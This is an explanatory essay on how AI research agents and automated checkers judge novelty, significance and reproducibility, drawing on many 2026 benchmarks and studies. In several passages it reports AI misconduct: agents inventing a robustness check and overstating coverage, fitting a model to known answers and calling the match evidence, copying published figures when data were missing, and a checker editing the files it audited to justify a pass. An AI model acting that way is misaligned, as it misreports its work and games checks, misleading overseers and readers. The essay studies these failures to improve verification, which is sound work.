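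The search comes back empty for 76 claims, and 6 of those are known, so an empty search leaves about an 8% chance that the claim is old. In general, if a share p of claims is known and the search finds a share f of them, the remaining chance is

p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + 1 − p).

If the search finds only half of the known claims, this chance rises to 18%. If the search finds 80% of the known claims but 60% of all claims are known, the chance is 23%. These figures assume that the search never wrongly matches a claim to a different idea.

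A second search that also found 80%, independently of the first, would cut the 8% to less than 2%. But two programs that send similar keywords to the same database tend to miss the same papers, so a second search usually lowers the figure by much less.

It is hard to know what share of the relevant earlier work a real search finds. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes another automated checker, points out that researchers have no agreed record of which papers a search should return. It proposes a benchmark based on the earlier work that peer reviewers cited to dispute papers' claims of novelty. This would measure how often a program finds what reviewers found, but it would leave out anything they missed.

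### Old ideas in new words

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts in language processing to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-written documents. Of these, 36 were research proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the study. The other 14 were proposals and papers that earlier projects had presented as examples of what AI could do. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source, and then emailed the people who wrote the suspected sources.

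The source papers' authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) had either copied a method step by step or taken a significant part of it without credit. The 12 included 5 of the 14 showcase documents. The experts reported another six, but Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the source papers' authors in those cases.

The instruction to presume plagiarism may have made the experts too suspicious. In four cases the source's authors lowered the expert's score by at least two points on a five-point scale, and the 24% reflects this. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

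One showcase proposal, about measuring how uncertain a language model is, centers on a "resonance graph". This is a different name for the weighted adjacency matrix in a 2023 paper, a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected. The rest of the proposed method also matched the paper. Experts in the earlier project reviewed the AI-written proposals without suspecting plagiarism and missed this match. On average, they rated the AI-written proposals as more novel than those written by people.

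The closest copies had also passed an automated check of the kind described above, which rejected only about 1% of proposals. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that only 38% report any method for verifying novelty, so many may not check at all.

To see which step of the check fails, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. When a model was given a copy and its source, it recognised the match about 89% of the time. When the model had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% for GPT-4o. If the models recognised sources equally well in both conditions, the search found the source about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o, which makes retrieval the weaker step. The plagiarism detector Turnitin and OpenScholar, an academic search system covering 45 million papers, found none of the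 sources for the 36 copies tested on them.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably search better. The test was easy in one way, because each copy had a single source, while real proposals may mix several. Every document was a copy, so the test doesn't show how often the models would flag an original paper as copied.

### Judging novelty with the earlier work supplied

Schopf and Färber tested how well models judge novelty without having to search for earlier work. They collected 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022 and 2023, and kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty. A language model summarized each paper's problem, objective and approach. The models under test received this summary with the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers and rated the idea from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

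The seven models did badly. Reviewers gave 15 of the 277 test ideas a score of 1, and no model identified any of them. The main measure was F1, which combines, for each score, how often a model is right when it gives that score and what share of the ideas with that score it finds. GPT-5 had the best average F1, 17.2 out of 100, and its ratings were off by 0.93 points on average. A program that gave every idea a 3 would have had a lower F1, about 10, but its ratings would have been off by 0.86 points on average.

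Yet the models' reasons resembled the reviewers'. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the points reviewers made about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new, and it seldom invented points of its own. A reader who saw only GPT-5's explanation could easily have trusted its rating too much.

The reviewers' ratings are an imperfect standard because ICLR asked for "novelty and significance" in a single score, so an original but unimportant idea could get a low one. The related papers came from each submission's own references, so the test left out earlier work that the authors had overlooked, which is the most damaging kind. The models may also have seen some of the submissions in training. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) tests for this by asking a model to name the conference or journal where a paper appeared.

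### Work that nobody has published

Even a perfect search can't find results that a team has kept to itself. Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that its AI agents had discovered a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that attack bacteria. The system has a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, next to a partner gene and a long array of repeated DNA. The layout of the repeats resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, but nobody knows what the new system does.

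Whether Claude's enzyme finding was new depends on which part of it is meant. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein.

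Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. He told the *New York Times* that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this work, but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that "many of us know about these systems".

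Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. It said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its molecular biologists had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies.

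Both sides may be right about novelty, because Anthropic's reply concerns what anyone had published and Mestre's complaint concerns what his team knew. If a result counts as new until it is published, the array could be new even though people in Copenhagen had known about it for a year. As Recul points out, outsiders can't compare the two findings while Mestre's work remains unpublished. Dated files from his team could show when they noticed the repeats.

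Those files wouldn't show whether Claude had learned of the repeats from the team. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in Anthropic's technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that transcripts of the agents' sessions show Claude recognising the unusual repeats by examining the DNA sequences directly. The transcripts are evidence about how the search went, but they begin when the agent starts work, so they can't show what the model learned in training, for which outsiders have only Anthropic's statement.

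## Significance and the judgment of what matters

A finding can be new because nobody had thought it worth looking for. Even if Claude was the first to notice the repeats beside the viral enzymes, nobody can yet tell whether the discovery matters, because the system's function is unknown. CRISPR began in much the same way. Researchers in Japan came across its repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, 25 years before others showed how to use the system to cut DNA at a chosen place.

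### Three kinds of significance

Apart from statistical significance, people use "significance" to mean at least three properties of a result. One is the size of a measured gain, such as a rise in an image classifier's accuracy from 81% to 84%. A program can compute the gain as soon as the run ends if the field already has an agreed score and a previous best.

Most research doesn't come with such a score. *NatureBench* (2026) screened about 5,500 papers from ten Nature-family journals and produced 90 tasks in which an AI agent tries to beat the published result. It excluded laboratory experiments, pure theory, papers with unsuitable data, and papers whose metric needed human judgment. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, clearly beat the published result on 17.8% of the tasks. Across the agents tested, 45.5% of the valid successes came from recasting a scientific problem as a familiar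 prediction task. Recasting a problem this way may be useful, but the size of the gain doesn't show whether anyone learned something about the proteins or cells being studied.

Another kind of significance is later use by other researchers, doctors or engineers, which nobody can count at publication.

The third is importance for a question people care about. A three-point gain in accuracy could matter a great deal if it comes from detecting tumours that radiologists miss, but not at all if more than 3% of the test labels are wrong. A reader who knows the field can judge this the day the paper appears, though the judgment may be wrong. A result can also be important without showing an improvement. A trial showing that a popular drug doesn't work could spare thousands of patients a useless treatment.

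### Citations as a delayed signal

The usual measure of later use is the number of citations, which a program can count without reading anything. Good and bad papers alike have no citations on the day of publication, and a few years may pass before their counts differ enough to distinguish them.

Even then, a count doesn't show why people cited the paper. They may have used its method, mentioned it as background or failed to replicate it. One of the most cited papers ever, published by Oliver Lowry and colleagues in 1951, describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution. Thousands of laboratories needed to do that, so the count is a fair sign that the method was useful, but it doesn't show that the paper reported one of the greatest discoveries in biology.

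Citation counts also don't capture use outside the literature. A doctor who changes a prescription because of a trial doesn't cite it, and researchers often stop citing an idea once it is in the textbooks. Counts also depend on the size of the field. A paper that changes the minds of all 30 specialists in a small field can have fewer citations than a minor paper on language models. Comparing papers only with others from the same field and year partly corrects for field size.

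Researchers can inflate citation counts by citing themselves, agreeing to cite one another, or asking for citations to their own work when they review a paper. AI makes this easier. If all 166 papers by FARS had cited the same earlier paper, that paper would have gained 166 citations without anyone having used it. A program can exclude self-citations and flag groups that cite each other unusually often. It can't easily tell whether a paper cites earlier work out of politeness or because it relied on that work, which becomes a bigger problem if developers train models to get citations.

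A different signal from later literature is available after only about a year. *IdeaTaste* (2026) describes a benchmark in which six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature available in 2025. The researchers measured how closely the proposals matched what the same research communities published in 2026. The models took up the communities' tasks and methods but rarely proposed the specific approaches that people pursued.

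This measure scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people did, so on its own it would give a low score to a good idea that everyone had missed. The researchers therefore had experts review proposals and real papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that most of these were weak and not merely overlooked. But the experts were judging expected success and could have been wrong.

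### How far reviewers agree

If judging a paper's importance requires a reader, the judgment may depend on who reads it. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recount in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

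Those two figures fit together because the conference rejects most papers. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and 12 are on both lists. Each committee then accepts 13 papers that the other rejects, so they disagree on 26 of the 100 papers, and each rejects just over half of the other's choices. The committees also judge correctness and clarity, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the disagreement is about importance.

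Reviewers agree more when they rank proposals that address the same question. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.57 between individual reviewers and a human panel. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.57 means that a reviewer and the panel agree on about 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, reached 0.42, or about 71%. Some AI judges gave scores close to the panel's average but still got the order wrong.

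Reviewers may no longer agree when they have to compare research questions. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics and paired the proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Without knowing which proposal came from a model, doctoral students and AI graders judged which design in each pair would answer its question more convincingly, and which answer would teach more about something important.

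On design, almost all the frontier models released in 2026 beat Snyder's published work, but the graders mostly judged Snyder's questions more important. The result on importance is hard to interpret because the doctoral students did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the models may be unable to judge what matters in politics, or that the quality of a political question may not be defined well enough to serve as a target for a model.

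### Two questions given to AI agents

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew a research question as well as anyone could. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an AI agent the main question from each of two teams' unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions, then had a member of that team who had worked on the paper review the result. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewer had already spent months on the problem.

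One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data. Neither question included hints about promising approaches.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the language model, additional GPU credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed one bug in OpenClaw, extended the five-day deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering for the research.

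Both papers were rejected. The one on personality traits got 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm got 1. Each got 2 out of 4 for significance. The personality paper scored higher for originality, 3 out of 4, but its own results showed that changing the weights worked no better than an existing method under a fair comparison. David Africa, who reviewed it, couldn't see what problem the approach solved. In the alarm study, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could, which Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

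Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final version of either paper, and the agents supplied code to reproduce every result. A checker that only compared the papers with the files would have found few problems.

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identified five ways in which the agents failed. The files show some of them much more plainly than others:

| Failure | Example | What a checker can learn from the artifacts |
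|---|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a good paper requires | Both agents drew conclusions from small, synthetic or hand-picked data | Where the data came from and how much there was, but not whether it was enough |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims | How each draft changed after a review, but not what a better response would have been |
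| Failure to abandon a dead end | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never looked for a seventh | When the agent dropped each approach, but not whether another would have worked |
| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent | The whole failure, from the usage records |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent never used its paid review | The whole failure, if the checker has the instructions |

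A program could detect the last two failures on its own, but correcting them wouldn't make a paper important. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent spent its entire credit in just over two days. It found a better dataset than the first agent's, but it still made no new contribution.

The agents also had their own AI reviewers, one of which saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It found many of the flaws the human experts considered most serious, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents gave them no special weight. Since both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one.

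Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the result may already be out of date.

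A larger test from October, *Into the Unknown* (Kim, Geng and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. This is the benchmark whose AI-written papers Alfaqeeh and colleagues used to test their number checker. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up their own work and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Writing the conditions in advance makes expert judgment easier to apply, but an expert has to write new ones for every question. 114 of the papers also failed an integrity check, so their problems went well beyond a poor sense of what matters.

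### Measuring the choice of experiments

Researchers often call the judgment of which problems and experiments are worthwhile "research taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures part of it with eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model, each with a score to improve. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the comparison.

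Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, also worked with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best human attempt on each problem became the standard. If that attempt took all 40 hours to reach its final score and a model reached the same score in 20, the model was twice as efficient with experimental compute.

On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because efficiency varied greatly between problems. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

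Experts were still better at telling a real improvement from chance. The strongest first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any later gain smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, but the experts' submissions had none either.

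Predicting results is part of judging what matters, since a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier runs. The best models' error was about halfway between the error of a naive guess that the score would stay the same and the lowest error that random variation allows.

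*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave agents more freedom than TasteVal, in which people choose the problem. Six models, working alone or as teams, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, estimated how likely each was to pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much each deserved pursuing. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three AI auditors judged the results.

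The auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious. The agents' top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke couldn't show that this was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first.

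Forecasts went somewhat better. Kanke used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a 70% forecast for an experiment that passes scores 0.09. The agents averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the pass rate from the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that designed them.

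Passing the threshold was a poor sign of an experiment's value. In one case, four agents or teams tested the same idea, and all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the non-obvious experiments, but they set stricter tests than the Claude models and passed about half as often, so a score that counted passes would have ranked them lower.

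All of Kanke's judgments of value came from AI models, which saw the results before giving their ratings. Without human ratings for comparison, the study can't show whether a person who knew the field would have picked the same favourites.

### Choosing a goal

Jaffe and Sherburn can compare two researchers because both are trying to raise the same score. Suppose instead that one team uses 10 hours of computing to raise a classifier's accuracy on a standard set of X-rays by three points, and another uses 40 hours to show that accuracy on this set doesn't predict accuracy in hospitals. These results have no common score, so neither team can be called "four times as efficient". If the second team is right, excellent judgment about experiments would only have helped the first team sooner reach a goal that matters little.

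Some choices of problem are easier to test because they serve a larger goal. If a company wants a cheaper language model, it can let two agents choose different problems to work on and see which one's results cut the cost more. But somebody still has to decide whether a cheaper model is worth having.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran a limited test of this judgment by hiding the scoring method for four of their problems, so Claude Opus 5.0 had to guess what would count as progress. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the human experts had known the scoring method. The problems also still had a score, which people had chosen.

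In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) give a model a research goal and the results so far, then compare the direction it chooses with the one the original authors proposed. They don't treat the original authors' choice as correct or use later citation statistics as the standard, so they can show that a model consistently chooses other directions, but not that its choices are worse.

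Some of these preferences are common to several models. Kanke saw something similar with one of the seven papers, which described a faster way to generate text and argued in an appendix that the method was correct. Four models each worked on the paper twice, once alone and once as a team, and in all eight attempts they began by proposing the same check of that argument. The check may well have been sensible, but eight proposals from such similar sources are weaker evidence of its importance than eight from researchers working independently.

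## What a checker gains and loses by reading the paper

A checker can't judge whether a study matters without knowing at least its research question, and many of the other checks also need some of the paper's text. But a checker who reads the paper also learns which answer to expect, and may then stop looking for errors or copy the answer instead of calculating it. Researchers have measured both effects by varying what AI checkers can see.

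### Reading without running the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI checker for research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. A typical study in this field looks for a circuit, a small set of a model's components that produces some behaviour, such as completing an acronym. The team tested the checker on 30 studies: ten in which an AI agent repeated known research, ten in which an AI agent investigated an open question, and ten published projects by human researchers.

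MechEvalAgent works through a list of pass-or-fail items under three headings. Under coherence, it checks whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. Under generalizability, it checks whether the finding holds for at least one example with another model or new data. Under reproducibility, it runs the code and has a fresh agent repeat the experiment. This agent receives the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the new results with the reported ones.

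Experts applied the same lists by hand, taking an average of 2.2 hours per study. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the items. Bai and colleagues also tried a version that read only the final report and one that could open all the files but not run anything, and agreement fell to about 45% on average. The full system caught 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and reported 51 more.

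An agreement rate of 45% is worse than tossing a coin, so the restricted checkers must have marked too many items as failed, not just missed problems. Part of the gap comes from the checklist itself, which has no "unknown" option. One item is whether the results are stable when the experiment is repeated, and a checker that can't repeat the experiment still has to give a definite answer.

The 80% agreement with the experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because a checker that passed every item would probably have agreed with them more than 75% of the time. MechEvalAgent passed at least three quarters of the items, and the experts found fewer failures than it did. The failure counts are better evidence that running the code helps.

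Those counts also have a weakness, because the experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each study. They wrote the checklist and built the agent that applies it, so they may interpret the checklist the same way the agent does. Not all of the 51 extra failures are oversights by the experts, since MechEvalAgent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant where the experts saw no problem.

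But at least one of the extra failures was serious. An agent studying acronyms had reported a correlation of 0.66 as a measure of how well its circuit worked, and the rerun gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples and hadn't said so. Since the new value was better, someone who only wanted to confirm that the circuit worked would have had no reason to object. The expert who judged this study reported no fault.

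Other failures showed up only when somebody compared the files with the text. One published project on removing concepts from language models had no code for two of the analyses in its paper. A checker with only the files couldn't have known that anything was missing. In another study, an agent concluded that its results strongly supported a hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance. A checker could find that score in the files but would have to read the text to find the faulty conclusion.

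The reasons for a choice may be in the paper or in the code. One expert criticised an agent for switching to a different language model without justification. The code would switch only if the first model failed to load, a good reason that the agent left out of its report.

These results fit the earlier test of design faults, in which a model did little better than chance with the paper alone and much better with the logs and code. But both tests started with the paper and added files, so finding out what the paper contributes requires a test that starts with the files and adds the paper.

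### Rerunning the code with the paper open

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes such a test. Its benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks based on 54 papers from political science, sociology, psychology and communication. The researchers ran every paper's code three times by hand and kept only results that matched the published ones each time, so that a wrong answer would come from the agent's error. They also removed titles, authors' names and any saved results from the files, and blocked web searches.

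A typical task is to report a particular coefficient, rounded to three decimals, so the agent starts with something close to a claim statement with the answer left blank.

For ten of the tasks, the necessary data are missing, so the correct answer is "No Data". One paper, for example, used records of people's web browsing to detect cheating on surveys in Germany and the United States. In the German data, which are public, 23.6% of respondents cheated on at least one question. The American data aren't in the files, so an agent can't calculate the American figure, but if it has the paper, it can look for the figure there.

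The researchers tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, three times each. They then repeated the test with the original paper added to the files, and again with the paper and a request to match its results:

| What the agent had | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
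| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and a request to match it | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70% | 60% |

Without the paper, both agents recognised every impossible task. With it, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts, because it tended to take the expected number from the text instead of reporting that the data were missing.

The overall score shows little of this damage because only ten of the 221 tasks were impossible. It also understates the benefit. On the other 211 tasks, Claude Code's accuracy rose from about 93% to 96%.

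It's hard to tell how much of that rise is real. If the data are available, the published number is the right answer, so an agent that copies it gets the same score as one that calculates it. Copying shows only on the impossible tasks. The same doubt applies to Codex, which failed to run the analysis for 27% of papers without the text and for only 5.6% with it. The paper may have helped Codex work out how the files fit together, or it may have supplied answers that Codex couldn't compute.

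Even a paper's title may help a checker find its published results. The researchers also ran both agents on the 28 social-science papers in CORE-Bench, the older reproduction benchmark. With titles and authors' names visible, both agents answered every question correctly. Without these details, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. This suggests that the agents may have recalled or looked up some of the published results when the details were visible.

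### Asking an agent to confirm a result

In the prompt in the last row of the table, a supposed principal investigator who wanted to report uncertainty accurately told the agent to explore defensible alternative analyses and choose the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". A real supervisor might well write a similar prompt.

The researchers illustrate the danger with an invented case. The code gives a treatment effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, but the paper reports 0.18 and 0.03. An agent trying to match the paper could drop some participants or adjust for different variables until it gets 0.18. Each change might be defensible, but the agent would have chosen it because it brought the result closer to the paper's.

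They conclude that the request made both agents worse at recognising impossible tasks. For Claude Code, they compare the 70% it scored with the request to the 100% it scored without the paper. But Claude Code had the paper in these runs too, and it had scored 63.3% with the paper alone, so the request did it no further harm. Codex did get worse, from 27 correct answers in 30 attempts to 18. With only ten different tasks, neither change is a precise estimate.

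Across the full set of tasks, the request helped Codex, which failed to run the analysis for 0.5% of them, compared with 12.2% when it had the paper but not the request. An agent under pressure to find an answer may fix a broken script that it would otherwise have given up on, but the same pressure can lead it to supply a number when there are no data. A person who wants an independent check should ask the agent what the code produces rather than whether the published result holds.

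### Guessing the question from the files

The agents also had to work out each paper's research questions from its anonymized code and data. Claude Code recovered 73.5% of them and Codex 70%. But Claude Code recovered every question for only a third of the papers, and Codex for about a quarter.

Those two results for Claude Code are consistent with misses spread over many papers. If a typical paper had three questions and the agent had a 73.5% chance of finding each, it would find all three about 40% of the time. With four questions, it would find them all 29% of the time.

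The prompt gave the agents the number of questions to find, and their files could include READMEs and questionnaires from which the researchers had removed only identifying details. An agent with only code and unlabelled columns of numbers would probably have done worse.

A checker that correctly guesses a study's questions from its code still can't tell which ones the researchers planned to ask. Suppose a script tests whether a message changes people's opinions, and then whether the effect is larger for older people. The code shows both questions, but not whether the researchers predicted the age difference or noticed it after trying income, education and region. A dated plan could settle that, and the paper at least records what the researchers say they intended.

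### Reports that mislead the judge

A report can also get credit for work the agent never did. Fei and colleagues, who ran agents on 100 research tasks, describe one agent that compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. The agent wrote that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other. No such catalogue existed, and the code contained only 21 features, to which the agent had assigned scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The agent also claimed to have coded both texts in full, although its downloads had been cut short.

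The rubric judge for this task gave the work full marks on every criterion. It never compared the report with the code, so it gave an invented check as much credit as a real one. Searching the agent's files for the catalogue would have shown that the check was invented.

A judge that knows the published answer can also mistake agreement with that answer for evidence. In a chemistry task, an agent had to explain why four similar compounds break down at different temperatures. It adjusted its model's settings until the model gave the known temperatures, then reported the close match as evidence for its explanation. The judge gave it 0.9 out of 1 for agreeing with the published conclusion, even though the agreement was worthless as evidence because the agent had used the answer as its target.

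Yet a report can also contain the strongest argument against its own conclusion. An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 reported a large energy difference in one chemical system and exactly zero in a control. In its review section, the agent explained that the way it had set up the calculation guaranteed a zero for the control. It kept the conclusion anyway and received full marks. Fei and colleagues' judging agent found that 82.5% of 800 runs had a serious flaw that the agent being judged had recognised but not corrected. That rate may be too high, since the judge had to list many problems for each run. Still, a checker who reads an agent's review section before its abstract may save a lot of work.

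*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, summarises a test in which AI agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. The agents had to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They had never seen the human method, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

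Suppose that ordinary training scores 50 on some test and the human method scores 60. If the agent's method closes 15% of that gap, it scores 51.5. Anyone with the three scores can calculate the percentage in a few seconds, without reading the agent's description of its achievement.

### What scientists thought of AI reviews

Expert reviewers read whole papers, and AI reviewers that do the same can be useful. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from AI agents using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read each manuscript and its supplements, as well as the code for the 74% of papers submitted with it.

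The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60% met all three conditions, compared with 48.2% of those from the human reviewer whom the scientists rated highest on each paper. The agents could make only five criticisms per paper, while people could list as many small points as they liked, which may have lowered the human rate. The best human reviewers' criticisms were correct more often, at 92.3% compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2.

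About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had, and roughly four in five of these were correct. The scientists often praised the agents for examining statistics and code. In a physics paper, for example, GPT-5.2 found that the main equation was ambiguous and that the code allowed two versions of the calculation, so readers couldn't tell which one had been used. The scientist who assessed this criticism was impressed, and admitted that they rarely open the code because it takes so much time.

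The agents' most common weakness was not knowing what a field considers normal. GPT-5.2 complained that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the complaint irrelevant, because CERN keeps such information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. The complaint was right about reproducibility but useless as a request to the authors, and the agent might not have been able to learn this from the paper or its files.

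The agents also claimed that things were missing when they were in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the methods section describes the correction and includes an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material. An agent that has read more files than its working memory can hold summarises them and loses details. A checker given both the paper and the files can therefore miss things it would have noticed with less to read.

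All the AI reviewers in this study had the text, so the study can't show how much the code improved their reviews. It does show that using several AI reviewers adds less than one might hope. A pair of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for a pair from different people.

### When to read the paper

Before rerunning a study, a checker needs at least a statement of what the study measured and which analysis produced the result, but doesn't need the published value until afterward. SocSci-Repro-Bench shows that this is practical, since Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks from the question, code and data.

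Giving agents the method section without the results might help with the remaining cases, but this hasn't been tested on SocSci-Repro-Bench, where the researchers gave agents either the whole paper or none of it. Removing the results also takes care, because when the digits in a table were hidden, Baek and Pradel's agent found them elsewhere. It is safer to have one agent rerun the study and another compare the results, as MechEvalAgent does. Neither should be able to change the original files, because in early tests MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, even though its instructions forbade this.

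Once the checker has saved its result, it can read the whole paper. In the survey example, it would first record that the American data are missing and then look up the American figure. It could report that the paper gives a figure nobody can recalculate from the public files. A checker that read the paper first might have reported the same figure as reproduced.

If the two results differ, the paper may explain why. It may mention a step missing from the released code, like the p-value adjustment in one of Baek and Pradel's tables. The checker should rerun the analysis with that step, keep both results, and note which sentence in the paper led to the change. Otherwise, a reader of the check can't tell whether the checker corrected a mistake or tried different analyses until one gave the published number.

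It is best to read the authors' conclusions after this comparison, when the checker knows what the evidence supports and can look for claims that go further, such as "strongly supports" beside a score of −4.2%. The checker can then also consider the authors' reasons for their choices and ask a specialist whether those choices are normal in the field. A good reason may change the checker's opinion of the design, but it shouldn't change the number recorded before reading it.

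## Training AI researchers on checkable rewards

Training an AI researcher with reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward for each attempt, but programs can compute rewards for only some aspects of research quality. A program can test whether code runs or whether accuracy rises, but not whether the question was worth asking. A model trained only on these rewards may get worse at the aspects they don't measure.

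### Paying for part of a job

Economists encountered this problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure, and that a fixed wage would be better. The usual economic models couldn't represent this objection because they included only one task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom modeled a worker with several tasks that compete for the same time.

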